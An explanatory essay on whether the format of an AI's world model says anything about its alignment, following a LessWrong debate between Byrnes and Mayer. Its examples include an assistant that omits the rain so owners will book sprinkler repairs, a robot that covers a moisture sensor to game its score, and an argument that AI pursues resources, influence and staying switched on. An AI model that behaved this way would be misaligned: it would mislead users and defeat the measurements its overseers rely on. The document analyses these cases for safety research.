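# What the low-level structure of an AI system reveals about its goals and behaviour

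## World models, their format, and the properties that matter for safety

An AI system that answers questions or takes actions usually contains a world model, which represents the state of its surroundings and how they change. Programmers have built world models from graphs of facts and tables of probabilities, and neural networks can form them in their learned weights. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much we can learn from knowing which format a system uses, and in particular about whether the format is relevant to properties such as the system's honesty towards its users.

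Suppose two programs keep track of a garden and answer its owner's questions. They use the same code to store exactly the same information about how often it rains in each season, when the sprinkler comes on, and what makes the pavement wet. One morning the owner asks why the pavement is wet. It rained in the night, and both programs have a record of it from a rain gauge. The first program reports the rain. The second earns its maker a commission on sprinkler repairs, and the maker has set it to send whichever reply most often leads to a repair visit. It replies that a wet pavement makes it more likely that the sprinkler came on in the night, which is true, but it leaves out the rain and offers to book a repairer.

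An inspector who learned only how the two programs store their knowledge could not tell them apart, but may still have learned something useful, such as where to look next. The AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Johannes Mayer disagree about how useful such knowledge is in the discussion under Mayer's post *Goal: Understand Intelligence*.

### Format, content, objective and behaviour

The format of a world model, or its low-level structure, is the kind of data structure or circuit that holds the system's knowledge, whatever that knowledge is about. Its content is what the stored items stand for in the world. A system's objective, or goal, is the outcome its choices tend to bring about because it selects for that outcome. Its behaviour is what it does in a given situation. The garden assistants' world models have the same format and content, but the assistants have different objectives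 and, on this morning, behave differently.

### Bayes nets

The assistants' format is a Bayes net, a graph in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point into it. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 2011) uses the example of a season, rain, a sprinkler and a wet pavement (a fifth variable, slipperiness, is left out here). The season influences both the rain and the sprinkler, and either can wet the pavement. No arrow runs from the season to the pavement, because the season affects it only through the other two. The numbers below come from *Directed graphical models* (Murphy, 2006), which has grass instead of pavement and cloudy or clear weather instead of a season.

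| Season (probability 0.5 each) | Probability of rain | Probability that the sprinkler is on |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Dry | 0.2 | 0.5 |

| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability that the pavement is wet |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 0.99 |
| Yes | Off | 0.9 |
| No | On | 0.9 |
| No | Off | 0 |

Nine numbers (one for the season, two each for rain and sprinkler, four for the pavement) fix the probability of all sixteen combinations, because

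P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler).

A rainy season with rain, no sprinkler and a wet pavement, for example, has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324.

Suppose the pavement is wet and the cause is unknown. The probabilities of the combinations with a wet pavement add up to 0.6471, and those that also include rain add up to 0.4581. The probability of rain given a wet pavement is therefore 0.4581 / 0.6471, or about 0.71, up from 0.5 before anyone looked. The same calculation for the sprinkler gives 0.2781 / 0.6471, or about 0.43, up from 0.3. (The two add up to more than one because both can happen on the same night.) If we then learn that it rained, the sprinkler's probability drops to 0.19, because the rain accounts for the wet pavement and leaves less reason to think the sprinkler was on. The standard name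 for this drop is "explaining away", and Murphy (1998) works through these figures in *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks*.

The selling assistant exploits this effect by not mentioning the rain. An owner who sees only the wet pavement should think there is a 43% chance that the sprinkler was on, while one who also hears about the rain should put the chance at 19%. The advising assistant mentions the rain because it lowers the owner's estimate.

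A Bayes net whose arrows follow causes can also predict the results of actions. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl and Russell, 2010) distinguishes seeing that a sprinkler is on from switching it on. Seeing it on is some evidence of a dry season, so the probability of rain falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Switching it on by hand gives no evidence about the season. To compute the result of that action, we delete the arrow from season to sprinkler, and the probability of rain stays at 0.5. Pearl and Russell also stress that the arrows represent causal connections in the world, not steps in reasoning. The net's tables don't mark any outcome, such as a dry pavement or a repair visit, as one to bring about.

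The objective is in the rest of the assistant, a short program that lists candidate replies, uses the net to predict what the owner will conclude from each, scores the predicted results and sends the highest-scoring reply. The advising assistant's scoring rule favours replies that leave the owner with accurate beliefs about the pavement, while the selling assistant's favours bookings. A programmer could turn either assistant into the other by rewriting that rule, without changing the net.

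Format, content and behaviour can vary in the same way:

- **Format.** Replace the net with a flat list of the sixteen combinations and their probabilities. The format is different and every answer comes out the same.
- **Content.** Change the 0.99 in the second table to 0.95. The content is now slightly different, but an assistant that only names the likelier cause will go on naming rain. A more drastic edit keeps every arrow and every number and lets the four variables stand for flu season, flu, hay fever and sneezing.
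- **Behaviour.** Let the selling assistant compare two candidate replies where it used to compare twenty. If the misleading reply is not one of the two, the owner hears about the rain, though the net and the scoring rule are as before.

Different objectives can also produce the same behaviour. After a night without rain, both assistants will blame the sprinkler, and both will be right.

The example is simpler than most real systems. A language model, for instance, has no single line of code where an inspector could read its objective.

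### Knowledge graphs

*Knowledge Graphs* (2020) broadly defines a knowledge graph as a graph whose nodes represent entities of interest and whose edges represent relations between them. A well-known example is ConceptNet, a graph of general knowledge, which had more than 8 million nodes and 21 million edges in the version described by Speer, Chin and Havasi in *ConceptNet 5.5* (2016). Each edge has a direction, a label from a fixed set of relations and a numerical weight, so the fact that a dog has a tail is stored as the triple (dog, HasA, tail) with a weight. Programs can add up the weights between two terms to estimate how closely the terms are related.

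Some of the assistants' knowledge would fit easily into such a graph, for example as (rain, Causes, wet pavement) with a weight of 4 and (sprinkler, Causes, wet pavement) with a weight of 2. But these weights are not conditional probabilities. They don't specify what happens when both causes are present, and nobody could compute the drop from 43% to 19% from them. Format affects which conclusions a program can draw and how much computation it needs to draw them.

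ConceptNet also illustrates the difference between information about goals and an objective. Its core relations include Desires and MotivatedByGoal. An edge with one of these labels records a goal as a fact about the world, and a program that reads the edge may serve that goal, thwart it or ignore it.

AtomSpace is a related format. OpenCog, an open-source AI project, describes it as a "(hyper-)graph database". In a hypergraph, a single link can join more than two nodes.

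### Induction heads

The remaining format comes from the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each position. Layer by layer, its components read these vectors and add to them. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key at every position it can draw on. It turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, then copies over a mixture of those positions' contents in proportion to the weights.

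An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. Given the text "A B ... A", it raises the probability of "B" as the next token. In the standard account it needs the help of a head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head always attends one position back. At the position of B it picks up the identity of the preceding token, and it adds to B's vector a record that A came just before.
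2. The text runs on until A appears again. At this new position the induction head forms a query from the current token, which amounts to a search for positions that follow an A.
3. The key at B's position carries the record from step 1, so it matches the query. Nearly all of the attention weight goes there.
4. The head copies the identity of B from that position into the vector at the current one. The network's output layer reads this vector and gives B a higher probability.

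The procedure works for any A and B, whether they are a first name and a surname or two nonsense syllables. Unlike the Bayes net and the knowledge graph, the induction head retrieves B from the text in front of it and holds no facts about things like pavements or dogs.

### When a neural network has a world model

A Bayes net of the garden is a world model because somebody built it as one. A network that has only learned to turn inputs into outputs may or may not contain anything of the kind. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer criteria for deciding. Their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. A state of the world, w, is the real living room at some moment. A camera, α, turns it into an input. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into internal activations, and the second part, f₂, turns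 those into commands for the motors. The network contains a world model if some function g recovers from the activations a simplified picture of the room, φ(w), such as the robot's place on a floor plan:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Both g and φ must come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance (for g, often linear functions). Without that restriction, almost any network would qualify, because a complicated enough g could perform the whole computation itself. In practice, the equation only needs to hold approximately.

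Li and colleagues add conditions that rule out less obvious trivial cases. The model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute the floor plan directly from the camera image. It is *emergent* only if no simple function could compute the floor plan from the output either. This excludes cases like a network trained to output the robot's position, which will naturally represent that position. The model is *causal* only if some aspect of the output depends on it. This last condition matters because activations have so many dimensions that a linear function may well extract some fact about the room that the rest of the network never uses.

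These criteria don't depend on good performance. Li and colleagues would not say that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicted every position perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences. They also leave the effects of actions for later work, so their criteria cover the state of the surroundings but not how it changes. The criteria don't include an objective either. Two vacuum cleaners could compute the same floor plan in their early layers, and one could then use it to find dirt and the other to find its charger.

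### Looking inside and testing from outside

Behavioural evaluation judges a system only by its outputs in chosen situations. Mechanistic interpretability explains a trained network in terms of its internal representations and computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the word "mechanistic" for work that also makes causal claims, which researchers test by changing something inside the network and observing the result.

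Both approaches have limits. Both garden assistants would pass a behavioural test that used only rainless nights, and Barez and colleagues note more generally that two models with identical outputs can compute them in very different ways. Mechanistic work takes more time and resources than behavioural testing. Its explanations often cover only part of what produces a behaviour, and even a correct explanation does not guarantee that anyone can control the behaviour.

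A *feature* is a direction or unit in a network's activations that corresponds to a concept. Researchers often look for directions because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues ask that a feature do more than correlate with its concept. Strengthening or suppressing the feature should also change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

A *circuit* is a set of a network's components or features, along with the connections between them, that together produce a particular behaviour. The induction head and the earlier-layer head it depends on form a circuit.

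A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a specific property from activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether it uses that information.

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no property stated in advance. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of a few features out of a very large stock. An encoder turns h into a list of feature strengths z, a decoder D rebuilds h from z, and training minimises

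‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most features to zero. Some variants drop this penalty and instead cap the number of active features, commonly at between 32 and 150. The features have no labels, so people or other language models work out what each one stands for from the texts that activate it most strongly.

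### Alignment properties

An alignment property, such as honesty, is one that bears on whether a system does what people want. Byrnes uses two contrasts to show why such properties matter. One is between advising a person and manipulating them, which is the difference between the two garden assistants. Stating what is wrong with the selling assistant's reply takes some care, because every sentence in it is true.

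The other contrast is between an unexpected good solution and reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the measure. Suppose an assistant controls a small garden robot, and its owner asks it to keep the sprinkler from wetting the pavement and scores it using a moisture sensor. The assistant might have the robot turn the sprinkler head a few degrees so that the spray misses the pavement, or put a plastic lid over the sensor. Both plans would surprise the owner, and both would get full marks on a night without rain. If the Bayes net has an extra variable for the sensor's reading, each plan cuts one arrow. Turning the sprinkler cuts the arrow from sprinkler to pavement, and covering the sensor cuts the arrow from pavement to reading. Someone who knows which variable is which can see that only turning the sprinkler keeps the water off, but without labels they would see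 only that each plan cuts an arrow.

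## The argument that storage format says little about manipulation

Mayer published *Goal: Understand Intelligence* on the online forum LessWrong in November 2024. Mayer, an independent researcher in Germany, studies how intelligence works and how a mind builds a model of the world. Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, replied at length in the comments. He studies the brain's algorithms for what they imply about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a capable person can do. Both think a large learned world model will be hard to understand by default. They disagree about whether understanding how a system builds and stores that model would help make the system safe.

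### Mayer's programme

Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, so nobody designs its inner workings. Mayer wants to write the algorithms of intelligence directly. He thinks the most important ones infer a world model that lets the system predict, plan and combine what it knows. In 2024 he was trying to extract useful actions, such as grabbing an object, from how one state of the world leads to the next, and useful concepts, such as a tree, from single states. The algorithms would stay fixed and only the world model would change, which should make the system easier to reason about. Its users would then give it one narrow task with very large consequences, such as running a copy of a person's mind on a computer.

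In a comment listed on LessWrong under *All of Johannes C. Mayer's Comments + Replies*, Mayer says he wants the program that does the learning to contain no unlabelled parameters, though the world model it builds would contain many. Byrnes had opened the exchange by asking about these parameters, since nobody can type in every fact by hand and a system that learns facts itself will store them under meaningless numbers. Mayer replied that someone who understood the learning program very well might be able to make the learned structures take particular shapes, and that these shapes might correspond to alignment properties. He compared this to programming, where a general rule against "goto" (a command that jumps to another place in the code) makes programs easier to follow whatever they are about.

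### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes thinks this is implausible. He made his case over several comments and never set it out formally, but it amounts to the following:

1. The safety of an AGI depends on distinctions such as advising a person versus manipulating them, or finding an unexpected good solution versus reward hacking.
2. A world model in any given format can serve a system on either side of these distinctions.
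3. If formats had important consequences for alignment, people could discover some of them by studying formats that are already public. They could assume that the world model is a Bayes net, or OpenCog's AtomSpace, and think for as long as they like about what follows.
4. Very little follows. (Byrnes offers this as a guess, and invites anyone who finds something to share it.)
5. The main obstacles to a safe AGI come from general facts about which plans work and what learning algorithms learn, and these facts hold for every format.
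6. Therefore, knowing the format of a world model gives little help in telling whether a system will manipulate people, or in making sure that it won't.

Mayer doesn't dispute that the distinctions matter. The garden assistants, with their identical nets, show that one format can serve both sides.

But that example shows only that format doesn't settle whether a system manipulates people. Format could still be good evidence about it, just as height is evidence about whether someone plays professional basketball but doesn't settle it. To show that format is no evidence at all, we would have to know that manipulation is about equally common among systems built on Bayes nets and systems built on transformers, and we have no collection of AGIs in which to compare the rates. When Byrnes calls alignment properties "pretty unrelated" to low-level structure, he is making a judgement about this harder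 question.

He also thinks some kinds of AI may be safer than others. He grants that language models arguably benefit from relying on human knowledge and concepts, and from reasoning in words that people can read. Mayer's system might have none of these advantages. These differences between designs are real, but they mostly come from what a model learned from and how it reasons, and it's hard to see how anyone could infer them from the existence of induction heads.

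### Taking up the Bayes-net challenge

We can try Byrnes's challenge by adding three variables to the garden net: the assistant's reply, the owner's belief about the sprinkler, and a repair visit. One arrow runs from the reply to the belief, and another from the belief to the visit.

The storage format does have a consequence for alignment that someone who knew nothing about Bayes nets would miss. A planner that relies on a causal Bayes net predicts that an action will affect only the variables downstream of it. If a programmer deletes the arrow from reply to belief, the planner will calculate no benefit from misleading the owner, because in its world model nothing the assistant writes can change what the owner thinks.

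It isn't much use, though, because the programmer has to know which variable represents the owner's belief. Removing the arrow also makes honest advice look pointless to the assistant, since advice works by changing beliefs too, and leaves it no reason to prefer a true reply to a false one.

So Byrnes seems to have won the challenge for Bayes nets, at least on this attempt. The result is weaker evidence about formats that nobody has invented yet, and Mayer hopes to invent one. Mayer also complained that Byrnes was wrong to ask him to brainstorm about alignment with a Bayes net in mind, because he finds that useful ideas come to him almost without trying once he understands how something works. That may well be how Mayer thinks, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to expect the ideas to work.

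Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the thread, gave a better reason to study the system first, asking how anyone could keep an AGI on target as it learns and changes without a good model of how it will change. Ruthenis expects the definition of alignment to depend on a formal theory of intelligence, much as the definition of a tetrahedron depends on a theory of space. Mayer thought this went too far, since people can reason about all solids with ten corners without describing any particular one. In any case, Ruthenis's question is about how a system develops, and an engineer could know that the world model is a Bayes net but have no idea how the system will change over the next year.

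### Restricting a system to the concepts it needs

Mayer did name some uses for knowledge of a system's structure. If he knew how the system stored concepts, he could define a general algorithm that finds the smallest set of concepts needed for a task, and the system would plan with only those. Mayer thinks that for very many tasks the set would include nothing about manipulating people, so the system would be unable to think about manipulation even if its world model contained that knowledge.

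Bayes nets already allow a simple version of this. In Pearl's full example, slipperiness depends only on whether the pavement is wet. A program computing the probability of rain given a wet pavement can leave out slipperiness, because the probabilities for slipperiness add up to one whatever values the other variables take. The arrows alone are enough to show that it can be left out, whatever the variables stand for. So Mayer is right that knowing the format can help with leaving things out.

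Byrnes replied that concepts about manipulation are often among the useful ones. He appealed to *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of the same means to serve very different goals. Money, influence over other people and staying alive would help both a person who wants to cure a disease and a person who wants to win an election. An AI system with almost any ambitious goal would have similar reasons to acquire resources, gain influence and stay switched on, even if its designers never mentioned these things.

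Byrnes gives the example of a system that looks for the best way to design a better solar cell. More experiments would help, but they take resources that people control, so the best plan includes manipulating those people. An algorithm that kept every concept the best plan needs would therefore keep concepts about human psychology.

The garden assistants show that the problem goes deeper still. Suppose that 40% of owners come to suspect the sprinkler when the assistant leaves out the rain, and 20% when it mentions the rain. Half of those who suspect the sprinkler book a visit, and nobody else does. The probability of a visit after each reply is

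P(visit | reply) = Σ P(visit | belief) × P(belief | reply),

where the sum runs over the owner's possible beliefs. This gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the misleading reply and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the honest one. Now remove the belief variable altogether and draw an arrow straight from reply to visit. The new table contains the same two numbers, 0.2 and 0.1. The selling assistant goes on sending the misleading reply, and its world model no longer contains anything about what owners believe. Taking away a concept need not take away the behaviour that we associate with it.

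Mayer's proposal does better with modest tasks. He asked which concepts are *necessary* to solve a problem, and Byrnes answered with the *best* way to solve one. A program can pick the most efficient of fifty materials from a table of measurements without modelling any people. But Mayer has a much bigger task in mind, uploading a human, and a system that does this will need to know a great deal about human brains. It would take further argument to show that the system could know all this without also knowing how to influence people.

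Byrnes also doubts that a general learner can stay ignorant of people. An algorithm that can look at a street and learn that cars exist will also learn that humans exist, and one that can work out how an engine works can work out human psychology. He considers some ways around this. Developers could remove humans from the training data, but that causes other problems. They could look for the concepts of humans and manipulation in the finished world model, but then they have to interpret it. Or they could build a separate module for humans by hand, but the rest of the world model would still learn from unlabelled data and could learn about humans too. Developers can weigh these options without first choosing a data format.

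### Limiting how far a system searches

A planner that uses tree search considers each possible action, then each action that could follow it, up to some number of steps. With ten possible actions at every step, there are 100 two-step plans, or 1,000 three-step plans. Mayer pointed out that someone who understands such code can make the system smarter or dumber by raising or lowering the number of steps. He thinks this is better than limiting the computation of a neural network, because we know what a limit on the number of steps means.

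Byrnes is entirely confident that people will be able to make an AGI dumber, whatever AGI looks like, because they can always give it less time or less information. But he objects that nobody knows how deep a search has to go before it finds dangerous plans, or whether dangerous plans take more steps than the intended ones.

Limiting the garden robot to plans of two steps can rule out a good plan and allow a bad one. If a lid is lying next to the moisture sensor, the robot can cover the sensor in one step. Redirecting the sprinkler might take three: fetching a screwdriver, loosening the head and turning it.

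Mayer has a point about closed settings such as chess. If a chess program looks only two moves ahead, we can be sure it hasn't foreseen a checkmate in five, because the rules define what counts as a move. But his own programme would give up this certainty, because he wants the system to discover high-level actions for itself, so that grabbing an object becomes a single step. Persuading someone to hand over a password could become a single step in the same way. As the system gets better at forming such actions, we can infer less and less from a limit of three steps about how far ahead it can plan.

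### Keeping dangerous minds out of the world model

Mayer's remaining proposal addresses a stranger worry. An AI might model a person so accurately that it ends up running a copy of that person, and the copy might try to escape. Mayer wouldn't mind if the copy were of a well-meaning person, since it could do a lot of good at high speed. But the AI might also have reason to model a dangerous adversary. Mayer hopes that understanding the code that generates the world model will let him constrain it so that such minds can't arise, or at least arise much less often. He says he doesn't know what the constraint would be.

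Byrnes answered that developers are already in the position Mayer wants to reach. A machine learning system has a store of information, a learning algorithm that updates the store and an inference algorithm that queries it. People wrote legible code for both algorithms and for defining what the store could contain, and only the store's learned contents are obscure. In a language model, the store is the network's weights, the learning algorithm is backpropagation, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error, and the inference algorithm is a forward pass.

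This reply is a little hasty, because an engineer can understand every line of a learning algorithm without knowing what kinds of structure it tends to produce, and Mayer wants to understand both. Still, his proposal needs a property that the code can enforce and that rules out dangerous minds, and there isn't much to evaluate until somebody suggests one. Mayer added that it is easier to prove things about ordinary program code than about a neural network. Byrnes asked what anyone could prove that would help, since the AGI will act in the real world, which is outside the formal system used for the proof.

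Byrnes's other response was that Mayer is worrying about the wrong failure. He considers a mind hidden inside the world model to be an exotic risk, very unlikely in this kind of system and fairly easy to reduce further. In his view, the obvious risk is that the world model, the planner and the value function (the part that scores how desirable things are) each do their job, but the system as a whole carries out a plan to wipe out humanity because it treats something in its world model as desirable when it shouldn't.

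Byrnes concedes that world models matter to alignment, because it matters what their contents stand for and which of those contents the system marks as worth bringing about. He regards this as a hard problem, partly because people can't read the contents and partly because the system will have to judge plans that lead to situations unlike any it has learned from. In the garden, for example, a learned variable might track both the dryness of the pavement and the reading on the moisture sensor for months, because the two always agree. If the system marks that variable as desirable, nobody will notice a problem until the robot finds a lid that can cover the sensor. This could happen with a Bayes net or with a transformer.

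*An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, 2024) gives another reason to doubt that constraints on the code would last. Benson-Tilsen argues that a highly capable mind must keep making discoveries that change it deeply. Strong pursuit of goals then acts on every part of the mind, and nothing in it persists unless something makes it persist. This applies to architectures, constraints and data formats. Mayer plans to keep his algorithms fixed, but Benson-Tilsen thinks fixed code offers less protection than it seems to. A programmer might write a system that stores hypotheses in one part of memory and updates their probabilities, but the hypotheses that guide the system could end up somewhere else.

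This is speculation about minds that nobody has built. One reader replied that the argument wasn't clear enough to analyse. Another found it hard to believe that an extremely capable mind would think it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. But if Benson-Tilsen is right, whatever an inspector learns about a system's format will eventually go out of date.

### String theory and perpetual motion

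Mayer hoped that understanding intelligence would reveal an obvious way to guarantee that an AGI won't try to manipulate people. Byrnes compared this to hoping that learning string theory, a proposed theory of the smallest constituents of matter, will reveal an obvious way to build a perpetual motion machine. Because energy is conserved, no machine can keep doing work forever without a source of energy, and we can know this without knowing what matter is ultimately made of. Byrnes argued that very general difficulties likewise stand in the way of any obvious guarantee against manipulation, whatever the data format.

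The analogy counters the idea that more detail must always help. How far we should trust it depends on how firm the general principle is in each case. Conservation of energy is an exact law that physicists have been testing since the nineteenth century, while instrumental convergence is a tendency. It gives us reason to expect manipulation from a system that searches widely for the best means to an ambitious goal, but much less reason to expect it from a system with a small task or an objective that gives weight to treating people honestly.

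Even in physics, the details still matter once the general laws are known. Thermodynamics sets an upper limit on the efficiency of a steam engine, but an engineer who wants to get near that limit still has to know about boilers. Byrnes works on how to build safe AGI, and doesn't believe it is impossible in the way that a perpetual motion machine is. So the analogy is a reason to expect little from research into formats, but we would need to look at each proposal to say more.

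### How much depends on "low-level"

Mayer objected that Byrnes had misread him. He was talking about "a higher level program structure", and he agreed that many low-level details don't matter. He said that often he would care only whether something is a sequence or a set.

Mayer's proposals support this argument. The depth of a search is a property of the planner. Restricting a system to necessary concepts depends on what passes from the world model to the planner, and keeping out dangerous minds depends on the learning algorithm. A programmer could attempt any of these whether the world model was a graph or a set of weights, although the details would differ. Mayer also does not believe that close inspection is always enough. In another note, he describes an AGI from whose computations no one would ever learn how to align it, no matter how closely they looked.

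Byrnes doesn't reject higher-level structure either. He suggested that Mayer think about brain-like AGI, since researchers already know a lot about how it would work. Elsewhere, Byrnes has written that something in human brains tends to make people nice to their friends and family, and that we might be able to put something like it into future AIs if their high-level architecture is similar enough to the brain's. His hope that architecture could help with alignment is fairly similar to Mayer's.

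Byrnes's claim is therefore narrow and rather convincing, because it covers only low-level structure. If it also covered higher-level structure, he would be arguing against his own research. His objections to Mayer's higher-level proposals have to stand on their own merits, and they vary in strength. His point about search depth, for instance, is hard to fault, but his reply about necessary concepts assumes a more ambitious task than Mayer's wording requires.

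Byrnes also argues that research like Mayer's would bring AGI closer, and *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes a similar point about most research that helps people direct AIs. This claim could be true even if formats revealed a lot about alignment.

Another comment in the thread warns about *streetlighting*, named after the man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, applies the word to researchers who tackle easy problems instead of the ones that humanity's survival may depend on. The comment gives the example of someone who explains the mind as a set of faculties. One faculty recognises a sofa and a doorway, another works out how to rotate the sofa to fit through, and others plan and carry out the movements. This account may be correct, but it doesn't explain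 where the concept of a sofa came from, where the desire not to damage the door came from, or how that desire guides the movements.

Benson-Tilsen appears to have written the comment. The comment ends with the question of what determines a mind's ultimate effects, which is also a theme of Benson-Tilsen's post. Mayer replied that he totally agreed, and that his main problem was how a mind can construct a model of the world in the first place. This is a fair answer to the question about the sofa, but it doesn't address the questions about desires.

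### The Bayes net returns in 2026

Byrnes returned to the issue in 2026, in the comments on his post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. In the post, he argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, will lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefits, unless someone invents new techniques. A commenter suggested building a brain-like world model and keeping it separate from the policy, the part that chooses actions. Developers could then run the policy inside the world model and discard it if it killed 200 million people in the simulation.

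Using the world model to find out what a system's choices would lead to is more promising than trying to infer alignment from a storage format. This approach relies on the fact that the program's world model can be separated from its policy.

Byrnes responded by again assuming a Bayes net, or at least a "fancy cousin" of one, with ten million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections, each with a numerical strength. A plan is a list of a few thousand node numbers. He asked what procedure would tell us whether that plan kills 200 million people. Manual inspection would also be too slow. Byrnes estimates that a person consults their world model about five times a second and edits it about as often. At that pace, a system would make 18,000 queries an hour, and an inspector who spent one minute on each would need 300 hours. An automatic check could keep up, but whoever wrote it would have to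 know which of the ten million nodes stand for people dying.

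## Format and meaning: readable structure with unreadable contents

The garden net has the same problem as Byrnes's net of ten million nodes, but the problem is easy to miss because each variable has an English name. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth argues that such names are much of the reason people find Bayes nets easier to read than neural networks, using Pearl's sprinkler net as his example.

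### The sprinkler net without its names

A program that calculates with the net doesn't use the names' meanings, so we can replace the names with random strings. The season becomes qv7, the rain m2x, the sprinkler tz9 and the wet pavement k4h, and each variable takes the value 0 or 1.

| qv7 (probability 0.5 each) | Probability that m2x = 1 | Probability that tz9 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
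| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

| m2x | tz9 | Probability that k4h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If k4h is 1, the probability that m2x is 1 is about 0.71, and the probability that tz9 is 1 is 0.43, which drops to 0.19 once we learn that m2x is 1. These figures are the same as in the original net, and the program computes them with the same multiplications and additions. An assistant that uses the net will also send the same replies as before, as long as the rain gauge still sets m2x and the sentence about rain still goes with m2x = 1.

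A person trying to read the net is much worse off. Suppose we know that it describes a garden with a season, rain, a sprinkler and a pavement, but not which variable is which. From the arrows, we can work out that qv7 is the season and k4h the pavement. In the original net, m2x is the rain and qv7 = 0 is the rainy season. But we could also take qv7 = 0 to be the dry season, m2x to be the sprinkler and tz9 to be the rain. The sprinkler then runs on 80% of nights in the dry season and 20% in the rainy season, while it rains on 10% of nights in the dry season and 50% in the rainy season. These figures would also fit an ordinary garden, and the second table doesn't help us choose between the two readings, because it treats the two causes alike.

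So a wet pavement makes rain 71% likely on one reading and the sprinkler 71% likely on the other, and the net's nine numbers fit both readings. To find out which is right, we would have to compare the variables with the garden, for instance by checking whether m2x is 1 on mornings when there is water in the rain gauge.

Wentworth uses the same net to model his own sleep. Season affects room temperature and exercise, these affect how well he sleeps, and sleep affects how much he gets done the next day. For him, interpretability means connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world, as a researcher does by finding a neuron that responds robustly to trees. Interpreting a Bayes net therefore means ignoring the labels and working out what each variable stands for, and he thinks we are no better at this than we are with neurons. A node called "tree" might not track trees, so we would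 have to test it. He suggests that we may be lucky that deep learning is ahead of its rivals, because people don't assume they already know what an unlabelled neuron means.

He is right about the labels, but interpretability covers more than naming. Even without meaningful names, we can see from the net that k4h is 1 only if m2x or tz9 is, and that setting tz9 by hand won't change m2x. Nobody can read facts like these off a table of neural network weights. A commenter on the post similarly argued that a Bayes net restricts how a system can reach its outputs and so leaves less room for dangerous computations. Someone replied that discovering that a neural network was doing Bayesian inference on a huge Bayes net would be a great advance, even if nobody knew what the nodes meant, and that anyone who builds with Bayes nets has that knowledge from the start. They added that a Bayes net without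 the inference algorithm is a circuit in much the same sense as a neural network.

Another commenter thought the comparison was unfair, because people write small Bayes nets by hand while neural networks learn from data. An engineer could also choose a meaning for every neuron in a small network and set the weights to match, and that network would be easy to read.

### Counting unlabelled parameters

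Byrnes agrees with the main point of Wentworth's post but thinks the title is too strong. He finds it plausible that a problem that takes N unlabelled parameters to solve with deep learning would take a much smaller number, M, with a probabilistic program. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, deep learning is obviously less interpretable and the title is wrong. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, calling deep learning less interpretable may still be true in some sense, but it gives the wrong impression because nobody can read either system. Byrnes would have preferred a title to the effect that logic and probability systems can be giant inscrutable messes too.

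The ratio is a thousand in both cases, so the absolute numbers must be what matters. If an inspector needs a minute to work out what one parameter means, five parameters would take five minutes, 5,000 would take about 83 hours, and a trillion would take 1.9 million years.

The count is still a rough measure. The garden net has only nine numbers, yet without its names we couldn't tell the rain from the sprinkler. On the other hand, language models can already suggest labels for the features that sparse autoencoders find, so each label takes much less work. But somebody still has to check that the suggested labels are right, and Wentworth's worry about the node called "tree" applies to them too.

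A researcher in probabilistic programming was more hopeful, and distinguished a program's structure from the names in it. When people design the space of programs that a learning algorithm searches, the resulting programs tend to have a structure people can follow, even if their variables have useless names. One such algorithm learned to model handwritten characters. The researcher also pointed to large models of the world that people have built and can use, such as the Unity game engine and an epidemic simulator called GLEAMviz, though perhaps no single person understands all of either.

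Byrnes accepts the handwriting example but doubts that it will scale. He imagines a learned program that models everything from the colour of tyres to when a mathematician should try a particular inequality. It might be a billion times more complicated than the handwriting model, and he sees no reason to expect its structure to stay readable. Another participant proposed that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Byrnes calls this an exaggeration and suggests "too simple to be sufficient for AGI" instead. Unity doesn't refute this version, because people wrote Unity and it isn't an AGI.

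### Tyres are black

In the comments on *Goal*, Byrnes began by asking Mayer whether a programmer would have to write facts such as "tyres are black" into the source code or a learning algorithm would have to find them in unlabelled data. Byrnes considers the first option hopeless, though he acknowledges that some people disagree, among them Doug Lenat, who led a decades-long project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. The second option produces an enormous data structure full of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36".

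The format of that entry is clear. It gives the probability of one thing given another, and a program can calculate with it. But we don't know whether the entry is about tyres. If the system has marked ENTITY 8593483 as desirable, we don't know what the system's goal is either.

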